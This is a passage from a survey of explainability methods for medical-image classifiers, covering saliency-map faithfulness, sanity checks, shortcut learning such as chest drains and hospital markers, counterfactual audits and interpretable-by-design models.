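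With two features there are only two orders. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try, so the software samples a few of them or groups the pixels into patches. Some versions of SHAP also use gradients to save time. Sundararajan and colleagues are also concerned that some of the part-hidden images may look unlike any in the training data. A chest image with a grey rectangle where the drain used to be might score low only because the network wasn't trained on images like it.

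### What the impossibility theorems prove

People who read a heat map usually want to know how the model's output would change if something in the image were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some methods, this cannot be reliably predicted from the credit assigned to each part of the image alone.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would have got by itself. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM either, because clipping breaks completeness (in the toy case, it raised the total credit from 1.5 to 3).

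An example with one feature shows the idea behind the proof. The feature is the brightness of a patch, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.5 in the X-ray. Over that range, model A's output climbs steadily from 0 to 0.4. Model B's output climbs from 0 to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.4, then falls, and is still falling when it reaches 0.4 at a brightness of 0.5. Completeness requires that the patch get a credit of 0.4 in both models, so no reading of that credit can reveal whether making the patch slightly brighter would raise the output, as in A, or lower it, as in B.

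Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features and to any pair of behaviours a user might want to distinguish, such as a model that uses a watermark on an X-ray and one that ignores it. Whatever rule the user adopts for reading the credits,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

If the rule guarantees a 90% chance of catching a model that uses the watermark, it can guarantee at most a 10% chance of clearing a model that doesn't, which is no better than guessing at random.

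The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is easily true of ordinary neural networks.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee, because it concerns the worst case among all possible networks. Training might produce only networks on which the methods work. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and compared the credits with the effect of varying one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

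The image experiment was a harsh test of heat maps because it treated each pixel as a separate feature. Radiologists don't care about single pixels, and a map could be wrong about most of them and still right about the drain. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers some support for this defence. It proves that crediting features one by one fails even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, but it also proves a positive result for methods that credit groups of features.

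Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out, as a developer does when painting out the drain. A heat map might still help the developer choose what to paint out.

### Scrambling the network

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained networks, including one that recognises objects in photographs, and replaced the weights with random numbers, working from the last layer back to the first. At each stage they compared the new heat map with the original.

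Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients to get a sharper picture, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed.

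Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Once the last layers were randomized, the correlation between the old and new values fell to about zero, as it should, but mostly because values had changed sign. A person looking at the overlay could still make out the bird in the photograph after several more stages of randomization.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned no real relationship between the images and their labels. For handwritten digits, integrated gradients still produced maps in the shape of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

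A map can pass these tests because it depends on the network's weights, yet still misrepresent what those weights do. Failing the tests may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct one and passed. In a photograph of a single bird, a method has little to highlight besides the bird, whether or not the network is working.

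*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) applied the randomisation tests to pneumonia X-rays. In a later, larger study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Li and colleagues tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around pneumonia. Five methods failed the weight test on the pneumothorax images, but only two failed it on the pneumonia images. This fits the finding that the task matters, and it means that passing on one disease is weak evidence of how a method will do on another.

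Arun and colleagues also checked whether the maps stayed the same when they retrained a network of the same design, and when they switched to a different design. Most methods were less consistent than networks trained specifically to locate disease. This result is harder to interpret than the weight test, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, and faithful maps of them should then differ. But it is still a problem for a hospital if a software update moves the highlighted area while the diagnosis stays the same.

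### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

The same study measured how well the maps picked out the diseased pixels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the eight methods scored between 0.02 and 0.22 for pneumothorax, against 0.40 for a network trained to draw outlines. All eight methods failed at least one of the study's criteria. If developers want to show doctors where the disease is, Arun and colleagues advise training a network for that purpose.

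Saporta and colleagues published the best-known comparison with human readers in 2022. Their dataset, CheXlocalize, covers ten findings, including pneumothorax and medical devices such as tubes. *SHAMSUL* (2023) reports that it contains 234 chest X-rays from 200 patients and 668 from another 500, and that two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined each finding. Three other radiologists marked the test images separately to show how closely experts' outlines match. One measure was the hit rate, which *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes as how often the single most representative point falls inside the reference outline.

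Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat map methods, and all did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven. It fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a map with such large cells.

A heat map may score well on such a benchmark even if it depends little on the image. The heart is always in roughly the same place, so a map that coloured the middle of every X-ray would do quite well at locating an enlarged heart. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compares maps with a guess based on position alone. On ChestX-ray14, a large public collection, the maps beat the guess for only a minority of findings. According to the paper, this collection has one annotation per finding and no second reader, so the result could be due to the difficulty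 of the task as much as to poor maps.

These benchmarks measure plausibility. A map can miss the outline because the method misidentified what the network used or because the network used something else, and the overlap score is the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar point in 2017 about a photograph of a butterfly, where their method also highlighted the leaf it was sitting on, and the leaf may well have helped the network.

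### Whether better-placed maps are more faithful

Many researchers accept that heat maps often highlight the wrong area and try to fix this during training. Explanation-aware training penalises the network for a bad heat map as well as for a wrong answer. Its supporters hope the network will then learn to use signs of the disease and ignore irrelevant features.

In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) tested a training penalty equal to the share of the hottest half of the Grad-CAM map that lay outside boxes drawn by radiologists. They trained 224 networks on chest X-rays, covering seven conditions, eight versions of the penalty (including none) and four strengths. The heat became more concentrated in the boxes, and accuracy changed little, although stronger penalties lowered average accuracy somewhat.

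As Faruqui and Dubey strengthened the penalty, the share of the hottest half that fell inside the boxes went down, even though the penalty was meant to increase that share. The share of the map's total heat inside the boxes went up.

They describe the improvement as greater "spatial faithfulness", but they measured only overlap with the boxes and didn't alter the images to test what the networks relied on. A network could keep the penalty low and still rely on the drain, because each cell in its last feature maps depends on a large part of the image. Information about a drain at the side of the chest can reach a cell over the top of the lung, and Grad-CAM will then colour the lung.

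Researchers measure faithfulness with tests such as deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, the software hides parts of the image in the order the map ranks them, hottest first, and records the score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. In the example in the table above, if a map ranks the drain first, the score falls from 0.87 to 0.35 and then 0.10, and the average height of that curve is 0.42. If a map ranks the lung edge first, the score falls from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.10, with an average of 0.59. The first map does better on the deletion test because its average is lower, but a radiologist would prefer the second. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest parts first, so a higher average is better.

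Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of test in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour. They trained one set of networks normally and another with a method that rewards networks whose Grad-CAM maps flip when the image is flipped. The training used no tumour outlines, but the maps moved towards the tumours.

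| Measure | Normal training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hottest point lies on the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heat on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by region (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of placement improved. Of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same, and the differences were no bigger than the variation between groups of patients. Akter and colleagues conclude that better placement is not evidence of better faithfulness. Their experiment covers only one dataset, one network design and one heat map method, but a single counterexample is enough to show that placement can improve without faithfulness improving.

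The normally trained networks identified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the hottest point on the heat map was on the tumour in only 7% of images. Grad-CAM may have failed, but the maps could also be accurate, because the networks may have relied on other parts of the image. Earlier research on the same dataset had found that the tumour type can be predicted from the rest of the slice, partly because of how the dataset's creators selected the slices. The deletion and insertion tests don't settle the question. Pituitary images had the best deletion score of the three types (0.07) and the worst insertion score (0.43), as would happen if the network's score collapsed whenever any part of the image was missing.

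Comparing each map with a random order helps with this problem, because a fragile score will also collapse when the software hides parts of the image at random. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of networks that detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. They divided each image into 196 patches and tested Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SHAP and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. All four methods beat the random order on every network tested. This is probably the best evidence here that heat maps contain real information about what the network uses, though they fall well short of a full account.

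### Whether stability belongs to the model

A model's explanations are stable if they stay much the same when something unimportant changes. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that a developer's claim of stability means little unless it names the heat map method.

They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five categories, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis, in two phases. In the first, they trained only the final part of each network, and in the second they adjusted more of its layers. They then compared the heat maps from the two phases for 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly after both phases. Their main measure was the area that was hot in both maps divided by the area that was hot in either, so a value of 1 means the hot areas were identical.

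They did this with two relatives of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ also gives each feature map a single weight but uses a more elaborate formula, while LayerCAM gives every position its own weight. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose two of a feature map's four cells have the values 4 and 2, and the gradient is 0.9 at the cell with the 4 and 0.1 at the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.3 and gives the two cells 1.2 and 0.6, while LayerCAM gives them 3.6 and 0.2.

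| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. Switching methods alone cut the overlap for InceptionV3's maps of COVID-19 cases from 0.720 to 0.404. A company could therefore pick the method that makes its product look best. Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to state which method produced the maps.

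They describe the rankings as reversed, which is a little strong because only the top two networks changed places. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so the network's design seems to matter as well as the method, and a buyer can learn something about the network when several methods agree.

Elangovan and Ting consider the objection that one well-chosen method is enough, and answer that nobody has established how to match methods to networks and that Grad-CAM dominates medical imaging through convention. A harder problem for their study is that it isn't clear the maps should have stayed the same. The second phase of training changed the networks and improved them, raising AUC from about 0.97 to more than 0.99. If a network has learned to rely on different parts of the image, a faithful map will change too, so stability is desirable only when the network's computation has stayed the same.

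### Noisy images

Kanamugire and Djoumessi also tested how heat maps are affected by poor image quality, which a cheap microscope may produce. They added three kinds of corruption to images that the networks had classified correctly: random graininess, scattered black and white pixels, and blur. They then measured the correlation between the Grad-CAM maps from before and after the corruption.

With mild corruption, the maps hardly changed and the correlation stayed above 0.9. The correlation fell steadily as the corruption got worse, but accuracy often stayed high for longer. One network, ResNet-18, still classified every test image correctly with 5% of the pixels turned black or white, although its average confidence had dropped to about 94%. Kanamugire and Djoumessi worry that a clinician could receive a correct answer with a convincing but unreliable map, and no warning about the map.

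This danger is greatest at moderate levels of noise. At the highest level, another network, EfficientNet-B0, was only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing between infected and healthy, so its predictions were a bigger problem than its maps. The stability of the maps also tended to follow the network's confidence, so a drop in confidence could provide some of the missing warning. The study recommends sending low-confidence and visibly corrupted images to a person.

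As with retraining, a map that changes may still be faithful, because noise alters the network's input and the network may reach the same answer from different parts of the image. Showing that the new map is unfaithful would require a deletion test on the noisy image. The correlation does show that a map from a clear image is a poor guide to what the network does with a noisy one. A company that validates its heat maps only on good scans has not shown that they will work in a clinic with old equipment.

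### Minimal evidence

*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) also responds to these criticisms, by building the faithfulness test into the method. For each image, the software trains a small second network to find a mask that hides as much of the image as possible without changing the classifier's diagnosis. The part left visible is the explanation. The mask must also keep the classifier's internal values close to the original ones, and the diagnosis must stay the same when random content replaces the hidden part.

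This has two advantages over Grad-CAM. The mask has sharp edges, so it can follow the border of a skin lesion instead of covering it with a blur. Anyone can also check the mask by running the classifier on the masked image. If the masked X-ray of the man showed only his drain and the classifier still reported a pneumothorax, his doctor would know that something was wrong. Audits of trained models can measure how often heat maps of any kind expose such shortcuts in practice, and experiments with doctors can test whether the maps improve their decisions.

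A mask can be sufficient for a diagnosis but omit other evidence for it. In the table of four scores, the drain alone gives 0.70, which is enough to diagnose pneumothorax if the cut-off is 0.5. A minimal mask might therefore leave out the lung edge, even though adding the edge raised the score to 0.87. In other images, two separate regions might each be sufficient, and the mask would show only one of them.

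Suhail and colleagues tested the method on breast tissue, skin, brain and retina images. They compared it with Grad-CAM mainly by showing examples, so there is no measured gain in faithfulness. After masking, the classifier's average confidence rose from 85% to 96% on the breast tissue images and from 75% to 93% on the skin images. They present this as a success because, in their view, the mask isolated the decisive evidence.

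A faithful explanation of a 75% score should show why the score was 75%. If hiding most of the image raises the score to 93%, the hidden part may have been lowering it. In that case the explanation leaves out evidence against the diagnosis, much as Grad-CAM does when it clips negative values. The mask itself might also raise the score, if the classifier mistakes a melanoma-shaped outline for a melanoma regardless of what is inside it. A developer could check by applying the same mask to an image of healthy skin and running the classifier on the result.

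## Audits that look for what a network has really learned

An auditor wants to find out what a trained network relies on. The usual accuracy test is poorly suited to this. Developers typically set aside a random part of their image archive, train the network on the rest, and then test it on the part they set aside.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 with a pneumothorax and 900 without. A chest drain is visible in 80 of the 100 and in 45 of the 900. A network that detects only drains will flag 80% of the diseased images and correctly pass 95% of the others. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, counting ties as half, is 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Test images set aside from the same archive contain drains in about the same proportions, so the network will do about as well on them. In an emergency department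 where nobody has a drain yet, its AUC would be 0.5.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A network trained on the first two sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

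Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, 91% of the pneumonia images in the pool came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from NIH. A pneumonia image and a non-pneumonia image drawn at random will usually come from different hospitals, so a program can pick out the pneumonia by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

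They then trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right helped but weren't necessary. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

The most convincing part of the study is an experiment using training sets that had the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the hospitals.

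| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network seemed to perform better when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the last column is imprecise, but there is no medical reason for the middle column to rise.

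Training and testing at one hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. The department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves.

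### COVID-19 models and the limits of outside data

In 2020, several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical detector using 408 positive X-rays from websites and the figures of scientific papers, and negatives from NIH's archive. The network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. CT models also performed worse on other datasets. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) describes one whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset.

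A fall like this could have an innocent cause, such as milder disease in the Spanish patients. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

Their heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left–right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To test whether the markers affected the score, they swapped them between a positive image and a negative one. They then made 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, and at most four moved the score further in the same direction. Swapping the markers, like painting out the drain, gives much better evidence than a heat map.

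They also warn that testing on outside data does not expose every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a detector that used either might still do well there. Chest drains raise the same problem. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that relies on common medical practice may work well in many hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

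### Networks that recognise race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms, and the chest X-ray networks also did well at other hospitals.

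The researchers then tried to find the feature responsible, first by checking how well other information predicted race without the image.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | up to 0.65 |

None of these performed nearly as well as the images themselves. When Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest parts of chest X-rays to hide differences in bone density, the AUC was still about 0.95. One ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole. The networks continued to work on images that the researchers had filtered until radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. Covering the areas that heat maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. However, the AUC was only 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases,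 so disease may contribute more than the table suggests. The researchers could not identify the feature the networks used.

These networks were trained to predict race, so the result shows that the images contain that information, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it. The article suggests that diagnostic models appear to use it, because earlier studies found different error rates for different racial groups, but those differences could have other causes. By contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given heart ultrasounds predicted age and sex well across institutions but not race, and that their predictions of race seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

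A drain is easy to paint out of an image, but nobody knows which feature to remove to stop a model from detecting race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend comparing a model's performance across racial groups, which is possible without knowing the feature.

### Counterfactual images

Heat maps show locations, so they are little help when a network responds to a colour or texture that covers the whole picture. A counterfactual image instead shows how a scan would have to differ for the classifier to change its answer. For the man with the chest drain, it might be the same X-ray without the drain. The usual procedure has four steps:

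1. The auditor takes a finished classifier and leaves its weights alone.
2. They train a generative model to redraw scans. Training rewards it when the new image looks real, resembles the original and gets a chosen score from the classifier.
3. For each scan, the generative model makes one version that the classifier calls benign and another that it calls malignant.
4. Experts who don't know which version is which write down the differences they see, and the auditor counts these over many pairs.

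DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this method to five programs that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes, two of them smartphone apps. The audit covered thousands of images, and two dermatologists independently examined the pairs. The study is reported in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and the journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

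The difference they noted most often was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also look for. ModelDerm, a program trained only on ordinary photographs, treated darker pigment as a sign of a harmless lesion in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Several programs also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture and pinkness. Pinker images shifted one program toward a benign rating and another toward a malignant one.

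DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about pinkness without the generative model, by tinting 20,260 images with ordinary software. The programs' scores moved in the directions the counterfactuals had suggested. The researchers couldn't check most of the other findings this way, because no tool could reliably change a lesion's pigment pattern without changing anything else. In photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with a malignant score, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the programs were responding to skin tone or to dim lighting.

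### When the generator causes the change

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that this method explains one opaque model with another. If the heart is larger in the altered X-ray, the classifier may rely on heart size, or the generative model may have drawn a larger heart because it learned that sick patients often have one.

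Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of this with RoentMod, which adds a disease to a real chest X-ray in response to a written prompt. A radiologist and a trainee judged 93% of 800 altered images realistic. But when the prompt asked for some other condition, an enlarged heart often appeared as well, in 35–50% of images for most conditions and 92% for fluid in the lungs. A classifier that reports an enlarged heart in such an image may therefore be correct.

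Making the images more realistic doesn't solve this. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated images from real ones, but even a perfectly realistic image can contain a change unrelated to the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues took better precautions in their skin audit. They trained the generative model to change only features that affect the classifier's score, and they compared two generated images so that any alteration common to both would cancel out.

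Kelly and colleagues' software alters brain scans without a generative model. For a scan that the classifier labels healthy, it finds the most similar scan labelled diseased, and the smallest set of pixels in that diseased scan that is enough for the diagnosis. It then gradually shifts the brightness of a small patch of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger patch. They report that the altered scans stay closer to the originals than those produced by generative methods.

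Every change can now be traced to the classifier, but the altered scan may not resemble any scan a hospital would produce. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to expose cases where a medically meaningless change flips the diagnosis. But the classifier may be reacting only to an unfamiliar image, as with the partly hidden images that SHAP uses.

### Planted shortcuts

None of these audits could be checked against a known answer, because nobody knew beforehand what the networks had learned. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such a check possible by planting shortcuts for networks to learn. In one experiment, networks sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from the youngest group. To confirm that a network had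 learned the shortcut, they pasted the tag onto other images and checked that the network switched more than 85% of them to the youngest group. They also trained normal networks that ignored the tag, and others that relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

Heat maps do fairly well when the auditor suspects the tag and examines images that contain it. Maps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map highlighting only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from the normal networks also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a heat map may highlight a tag that the network ignores. All four methods had trouble with the blur.

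To model an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues assumed the auditor sees only images without the tag. They compared the maps of tag-reliant and normal networks on such images and concluded that the methods would not reveal the shortcut. For three of the four methods, however, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. But an auditor rarely has a normal copy of the network for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that is absent from the image.

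This test is harder than the task many auditors face. Drains and left–right markers are common in hospital archives, so someone browsing heat maps has a good chance of seeing one highlighted, as happened with the COVID-19 detectors. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare the methods.

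Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating for a classifier with a planted shortcut was 4 when people saw only its predictions. It was 3 when they also saw explanations but were not warned about shortcuts, so the explanations raised doubts without leading people to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who were warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names. Among people who were warned but saw heat maps instead, it was 3.

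### Audits of foundation models

Foundation models learn from far more images than the networks Zech and colleagues tested, but they can still learn to recognize which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models that read microscope slides of tissue. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and all ten models strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from. When a classifier built on one of these models got the cancer type wrong, the error could often be traced to slides of other cancers from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the hospital could be predicted from nine of the ten models with 93–99% accuracy. That paper also describes a later analysis of 20 models, where models with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust. Correcting for differences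 in staining and between hospitals did not eliminate the loss of performance.

Cooke and colleagues used RoentMod to audit two foundation models for chest X-rays and two older networks. Adding one disease to a normal X-ray raised the models' scores for other diseases. In Ark+, one of the foundation models, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every condition tested. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat signs of general illness as evidence for each disease. Some of the increase could come from the enlarged hearts and other unrequested findings that RoentMod adds. But when they retrained a network on a mixture of real and altered images, its AUC on real images from other hospitals improved for five of six conditions, which suggests that the shortcuts were at least partly real.

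In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They cite an older network whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. For a classifier built on MedCLIP, the figures were 0.840 and 0.812.

MedCLIP may still rely on drains despite the smaller gap. The drain group in this comparison includes thousands of patients without a pneumothorax. Detecting drains can't help a network rank patients who all have one, so a network that relied on them could do equally well in both groups. A more revealing test would compare patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, because a network that relied on drains would tend to rank them the wrong way round.

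Any such test needs accurate records of who has a drain. For patients without a pneumothorax, Pedersen and colleagues used labels that another network had produced. They looked at five images themselves and found drains in three that the labels marked as drain-free.

### What an audit can establish

These cases suggest that each method suits some kinds of shortcut better than others.

| Method | Marker that differs between hospitals | Drain, common in most hospitals | Tint or blur across the image |
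|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data | Accuracy falls, but the cause stays unknown | Likely to miss it | Accuracy falls if the new images differ |
| Subgroup results | Works if someone has labelled the markers | Works if someone has labelled the drains | Few datasets have the labels |
| Heat maps | Can suggest it, with false alarms | Can suggest it, with false alarms | Poor |
| Counterfactual images | Can show it, if the generator can draw it | Can show it, if the generator can draw it | Can show it, as with pink skin |

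An auditor can combine these methods. Heat maps and counterfactuals are most useful for suggesting which features the network may rely on. The auditor can then change one of those features, rerun the network and measure the effect. If swapping a marker reliably changes the diagnosis, the network relies on markers, at least in images like those tested. Outside data and subgroup results can then show how much harm that reliance does.

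Failing to find a shortcut is much weaker evidence. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* describes networks, called detectives, that each respond to one suspected cue, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one COVID-19 collection and none in three others, but those three could still contain a cue for which nobody had built a detective.

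Rare cues are easy to miss too. If a cue appears in one X-ray in 1,000, an auditor who examines 500 random X-rays has a 61% chance of never seeing it. Experts who compare counterfactuals can record only differences they can see and describe, and the race study suggests that networks can use information that people can't see or describe. An auditor who finds nothing can truthfully report which cues they tested, on how many images, and the smallest effect they would have detected.

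## Comparisons of models built to be understood with opaque models

An auditor who finds no shortcut in an opaque classifier still doesn't know how it works. A developer can avoid part of this problem by building a model that is interpretable by design, such as one that measures the gap between the lung and the chest wall. The usual objection is that such a model will miss more disease. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and trust in deep learning for cancer imaging*, describe a "fundamental trade-off" between predictive performance and transparency, and say that models such as decision trees often lack the capacity to handle images.

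The claim is that, on the same data and task, the most accurate interpretable model is less accurate than the most accurate opaque one. Testing it requires comparing the best models of each kind, so it isn't enough to show that a new network beats an old decision tree or that an interpretable model matches a mediocre network. Logic alone can't settle the question. With unlimited data, an unrestricted network should never do worse than an interpretable model, because it can in principle compute anything the interpretable model can. But a network that learns from a few thousand images can pick up accidental patterns that a restricted model can't represent, so the restriction may raise accuracy on new patients.

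### Rudin's argument from many good models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The same criticism of this idea was expressed at a UK regulator's workshop. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

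Another example is the prediction of failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers improved accuracy more by reading their models, which helped them notice and correct errors in the data.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose error is within a small margin of that of the most accurate model found. With limited data, this set can be very large. If one model is wrong about 50 of 500 patients and another about 53, the data give little reason to prefer either, and many different formulas may do about as well. The more varied these formulas are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform about equally on the same data.

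This makes an accurate simple model likely in some settings but doesn't guarantee one. All the models in a large set could be complicated, and Rudin admits that finding a simple one can be very hard computationally.

The argument is also much weaker for images than for tables of patient data. Each column in a table, such as age or blood pressure, already means something, so a short rule can use it. An X-ray supplies only pixel brightnesses, and no short rule about individual pixels will find a pneumothorax, because moving the patient two centimetres changes nearly all of them. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in image recognition, and makes the strongest claims only for data with meaningful features. The two main designs for interpretable imaging both use an opaque network to turn pixels into such features, then make the later steps readable.

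### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck predicts named findings from the image, then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a way to turn almost any network into one:

1. Radiologists label every training image with the findings, such as "bone spur", as well as the diagnosis.
2. A network, $g$, learns to give each finding a score from the pixels $x$, so $\hat c=g(x)$.
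3. A smaller model, $f$, learns to predict the diagnosis from those scores without seeing the image, so $\hat y=f(\hat c)$.
4. A doctor who disagrees with a score can change it, and $f$ recalculates the diagnosis.

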